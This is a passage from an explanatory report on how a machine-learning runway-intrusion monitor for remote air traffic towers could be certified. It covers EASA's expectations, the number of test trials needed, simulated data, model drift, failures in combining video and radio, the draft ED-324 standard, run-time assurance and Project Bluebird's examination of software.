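Anyone who starts with an existing network, as TRUSTY's researchers did with YOLO-World and Whisper, has trouble tracing the origin of its training data, because other companies and researchers chose the pictures and recordings. EASA allows a manufacturer to treat a later stage as the origin of outside data if the manufacturer explains how that data was managed up to then. It would be hard to write a convincing explanation for a network trained on huge collections from the internet.

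### Training and the limits of theory

EASA expects the manufacturer to document the model's structure, the learning algorithm, the starting values and the results of training. The process should be reproducible. Engineers should also retrain the model with slightly different data and random starting values to see whether it behaves the same way. If one version detects vans in snow and the next doesn't, the first version's success depended partly on chance.

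The manufacturer also has to estimate how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. Statistical learning theory provides an upper limit on this gap:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

Here *N* is the number of independent training examples, *d* measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 100 million examples, *d* at one million and *δ* at 5%, the limit is 0.23, so the theory can't rule out an error rate of up to 23% on new data, even for a monitor that made almost no errors in training. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 17 trillion examples.

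The real gap is usually much smaller, but a safety case needs evidence that it is. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and accepts limits calculated from a large, separate test set instead.

### How many trials are enough

A trial here is one staged intrusion, which the monitor either detects in time or misses. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

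(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. Any miss raises the number:

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

If staff could stage 25 intrusions a night on a closed runway, 3,000 would take 120 nights and 300,000 would take almost 33 years. Also, 25 intrusions staged with one van and one driver on the same foggy night would not be fully independent.

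A good monitor can also fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Manufacturers will be tempted to correct the model and run the same test again, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set because the engineers now know what is in it, so they may need another 3,000 intrusions.

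An invented test report for the monitor might contain these results:

| Condition | Intrusions | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Requirement of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3,200 | 0 | 1 in 1,070 | Met |
| Clear night | 3,200 | 1 | 1 in 675 | Not shown |
| Fog | 400 | 0 | 1 in 134 | Not shown |
| Snow | 3,200 | 12 | 1 in 165 | Failed |

The fog result, with no misses, is weaker evidence than the clear-night result, with one. More trials might still show that the monitor is safe enough in both conditions. In snow it missed one intrusion in 267, a rate far too high to be due to chance, so the manufacturer would have to improve the model or remove snow from its operating domain.

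False alarms are much easier to measure because the monitor can run on normal traffic while the controller ignores its alarms. Three weeks without a false alarm would be enough to show a rate below one a week, provided those weeks, unlike three weeks in June, were typical of the year.

EASA also wants evidence that the trained model is stable, meaning that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. Testers could brighten a picture by 2%, shake the camera slightly or add a little radio noise. If the van then disappears from the monitor's output, the model fails the check, even if it found the van in the original recording.

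### Simulated intrusions and synthetic speech

EASA says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example to cover extreme conditions. Few airports could close a runway for 120 nights, and none can produce fog on demand. A simulator can safely put a van in front of a landing airliner thousands of times.

If a monitor detected all of 300,000 simulated intrusions, that would show a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 for intrusions in that simulator. If the simulated fog dims every object but leaves out the glow around runway lights, the monitor may do well in simulation but badly at the airport. Training on the same artificial fog would make this worse, because the model could learn patterns specific to the simulator that improve its test results.

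The manufacturer could check the simulator by staging 400 real intrusions and rebuilding each one in software, with the same vehicle, weather and camera. If the monitor missed eight of the real intrusions but only one of the simulated ones, the simulated intrusions would be too easy to detect. The simulator could still help find faults, because an intrusion that the monitor misses in simulation is worth staging for real.

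Radio speech needs similar treatment. Actors can read emergency messages in many accents, and engineers can add static, but a calm reader doesn't sound like a driver who has just seen an airliner coming. Real emergency recordings used for training can't also be used for testing. The same applies to reconstructions of Haneda and LaGuardia, which every manufacturer will presumably want to use.

### On the tower's computer and after opening day

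Engineers normally train a model on powerful machines and then shrink it to run on the tower's computer. They may remove connections or store each weight in fewer bits. A weight stored in eight bits can have only 256 values, so it has to be rounded. The rounding might lower the confidence score of a distant van from 0.51 to 0.49, just below an alert threshold of 0.5. EASA asks manufacturers to assess the effect of such changes and to rerun the test set on the installed version.

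For the hypothetical monitor, this second test should run with every camera active and several people talking at once. A correct alert that takes four seconds would fail the two-second requirement. Late alerts are a real risk, given that the processor was overloaded in DLR's speech trial.

The monitor's surroundings change after it enters service. The airport may repaint its vans or install new lights, or a new airline's pilots may have unfamiliar accents. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance model drift, and EASA wants manufacturers to look for it in recorded data. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

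False alarms are easy to count in service, but nobody is notified when the monitor misses something. Routine runway crossings could help reveal these misses. If vans with transponders cross 20 times a day, the airport can check each time whether the video network detected the van and whether the speech network interpreted the clearance correctly. That gives 3,000 trials in five months at little cost. These trials wouldn't test the final alert, because the vans have permission to cross, and vehicles without transponders may look different. But a sudden rise in undetected vans would be a clear reason to switch the monitor off.

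### When video and radio disagree

A monitor that uses two kinds of data can fail even when each network works well alone, so the manufacturer has to test the combination:

| Check | Test | Result that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time alignment | Delay the transcript by 1, 2 and 5 seconds | A van with clearance sets off an alert because the clearance arrives late |
| Lost radio | Cut the audio during staged intrusions | Misses exceed 1 in 1,000, or the controller gets no warning that the radio data is missing |
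| Frozen video | Repeat an old picture of an empty runway | The monitor continues to report a clear runway |
| Conflicting data | The driver says "holding" while the van rolls forward | No alert |
| Outside the domain | Use thick fog or another language | The monitor appears to work normally |

Speech is hard to align with video because it takes time to say and transcribe. A controller may need three seconds to give a crossing clearance, and the transcript may follow two seconds later. If the van moves off immediately, the video shows it moving before the clearance reaches the monitor. The software therefore has to record when the words were spoken, not when it finished processing them, and may have to wait briefly before assessing a van that has moved. This wait uses up part of the two seconds allowed for an alert.

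When a channel fails, the software needs a substitute for the missing data. EASA mentions filling gaps in training data with an average value, which may be acceptable for a missing radar position but not for a missing radio instruction, because "cross" and "hold" have no average. Treating lost radio as a lack of permission will trigger an alert for every van on the runway, while assuming permission will cause the monitor to miss intruders. A better fallback is a simpler rule that uses video alone and warns of any vehicle on the runway when an aircraft is about to land. The manufacturer would have to test this mode separately.

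Systems with several sensors can degrade gracefully when one fails, as Kshirsagar writes in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, but having several sensors doesn't guarantee this. In normal traffic, drivers nearly always do what they say, so a network trained on it may learn to give more weight to a driver saying "holding" than to a few unclear pixels of the van moving. The training and test data need enough staged cases where the driver's words and the video disagree to prevent and detect this.

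To recognise unfamiliar inputs, engineers can train a separate detector that estimates how likely a picture or recording is to belong to the design domain. Testing it takes fairly little work because nobody has to label the objects in the pictures. But this detector makes errors too, and it may overlook unusual combinations of familiar things, such as a line of snowploughs crossing on a single clearance.

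### A new version or a second airport

Retraining can correct one error and introduce another. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings would show which results have changed. If the new version finds 40 vans that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one found, it is better overall, but engineers still need to explain those ten misses. Recordings that engineers used to improve the monitor can't support a new claim of 1 in 1,000.

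At a second airport, much of the evidence about the development process, the code and the hardware should still apply, but the miss rate may differ because the cameras have a different height and angle, the vans are a different colour, and the holding points have different names. If the second airport stages 300 intrusions and the monitor finds them all, that shows a miss rate below 1 in 100 there. To support a lower rate with results from the first airport, experts would again have to judge whether the two airports are similar enough. Small airports, the main market for remote towers, are the least able to pay for thousands of trials.

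### Standards and approvals

No finished aviation standard yet specifies exactly what this manufacturer should do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The standard, which will be named both ARP6983 and ED-324, will apply to aircraft and air traffic equipment. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to establish industrial best practices for this kind of AI.

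The August 2025 draft covers models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It groups one or more models and the data processing they need into a single "machine learning constituent", which for the runway monitor could include all three networks. SAE International and EUROCAE take a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting thresholds for acceptable error. The draft excludes human factors and information security, so a manufacturer could follow all of it without finding out whether controllers notice the alert.

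The draft standard covers air traffic software up to assurance level 2, one level stricter than EASA's concept paper accepts for machine learning. Unless EASA changes its position, it could still refuse approval to a manufacturer that meets the standard at level 2.

Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027 and may be more useful to a tower manufacturer than the standard itself.

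In the United States, the FAA released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The Air Current describes it as a "living document" with seven guiding principles, an incremental approach and an emphasis on treating AI as a tool, not a human. The roadmap covers ground systems as well as aircraft and builds on existing aviation processes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, which the FAA says the industry lacks, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The FAA also planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a route to certification, Urban Air Mobility News reported. That would help the manufacturer start discussions with the FAA, but not decide how many vans to put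 on a runway to test the monitor.

Under Europe's binding general rules for air traffic equipment, a product needs a certificate from EASA, a declaration by an approved manufacturer that the design complies, or a statement of compliance, depending on its function. Equipment that helps controllers prevent collisions needs a certificate, so the monitor would probably need one. In December 2025, EASA proposed updates to the specifications for all three routes, with comments open until 11 March 2026. The certificate would cover the product, but the tower's operator would still have to assess the change at its own airport.

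The comment period for EASA's first proposal for AI rules closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

### Limiting what the model can do

Run-time assurance is a way to use a model that nobody can fully verify. A second, simpler program, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, checks the model's output and changes any that would break a safety rule. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced aircraft control systems. They describe ASTM F3269-21, a standard for unmanned aircraft, and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for the method.

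Their main example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, contains no machine learning. The pilot flies, and the system takes over only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolling the wings level and pulling up. By 2023 it had been credited with saving 13 pilots. Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. They made it wait until after a pilot would normally react, which keeps unnecessary interventions rare.

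In a tower, this method would suit software that issues instructions. A fixed rule could block any crossing clearance while radar shows an arriving aircraft less than 60 seconds from the runway. The model could not clear a van to cross at that moment, however badly it had learned, as long as the radar was right.

The method does much less for the runway monitor, whose most dangerous error is a missing alert. A checking program can block a bad instruction, but it can't supply a missing alert unless it has its own way of finding the van, which the airport could then use for the alert directly. A more modest arrangement would keep the existing fixed-rule alerts and let the learned monitor add alerts but never cancel any. If the learned monitor missed something, the controller would still have the same alerts as before. The remaining risks would be extra false alarms and a controller who looks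 at the runway less often because the monitor is there.

### Examining software like a trainee controller

Project Bluebird asked instructors to judge software as they judge students. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted a five-month NATS course for new en-route controllers. They used it to assess Hawk and Falcon, the rule-based and planning programs that controllers had criticised in the study by Procter and colleagues. Neither program is a learned model, but the method would work for one.

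The developers can practise on about 30 exercises but don't see the examination exercises in advance. In the examination, a program directs traffic in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor grades each competency on a four-point scale and explains the grade in writing. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether the program is satisfactory. It has to be satisfactory in every area, so efficient routing can't make up for poor safety. The framework covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but leaves out radio communication and human factors.

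Instructors can notice weaknesses that a count of errors would miss. NATS teaches students to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. A program that always turns aircraft away at the last moment might never breach the minimum separation distance, but an instructor would mark it down. Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree by having at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 scenarios, some run by students and some by software.

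Three half-hour runs are very weak statistical evidence. If a program makes no dangerous error in 90 minutes, its true rate could still be as high as two an hour, at 95% confidence. Examiners can pass students on similar evidence because they know roughly how human skill carries over to new situations, and because students train further before they get a licence. A neural network may handle 30 difficult exercises and then fail at something no student would find hard. The examination would therefore be a useful addition to thousands of automatic trials, especially for software that gives instructions.

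Any such examination is only as good as the simulator. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe how Project Bluebird plans to justify its simulator. They use an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. The main claim is that the simulator has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Accuracy is how closely the simulator matches recorded data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything important is missing. The researchers also have to state their assumptions, so that critics can challenge specific ones.

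Keane and colleagues do not yet say they have proved their main claim. Their case sets out the evidence they still need, and it excludes airports. The simulator's radar data arrives every six seconds, which is adequate for cruising aircraft, but a landing airliner at 140 knots covers more than 400 metres in that time. The structure of the case would still suit a runway simulator. One claim might be that simulated fog hides vans as much as real fog does, with the 400 staged intrusions as evidence. Another would be that the simulator includes everything that regularly confuses the cameras, which is harder to support because the engineers can only include the causes of confusion they already know about.
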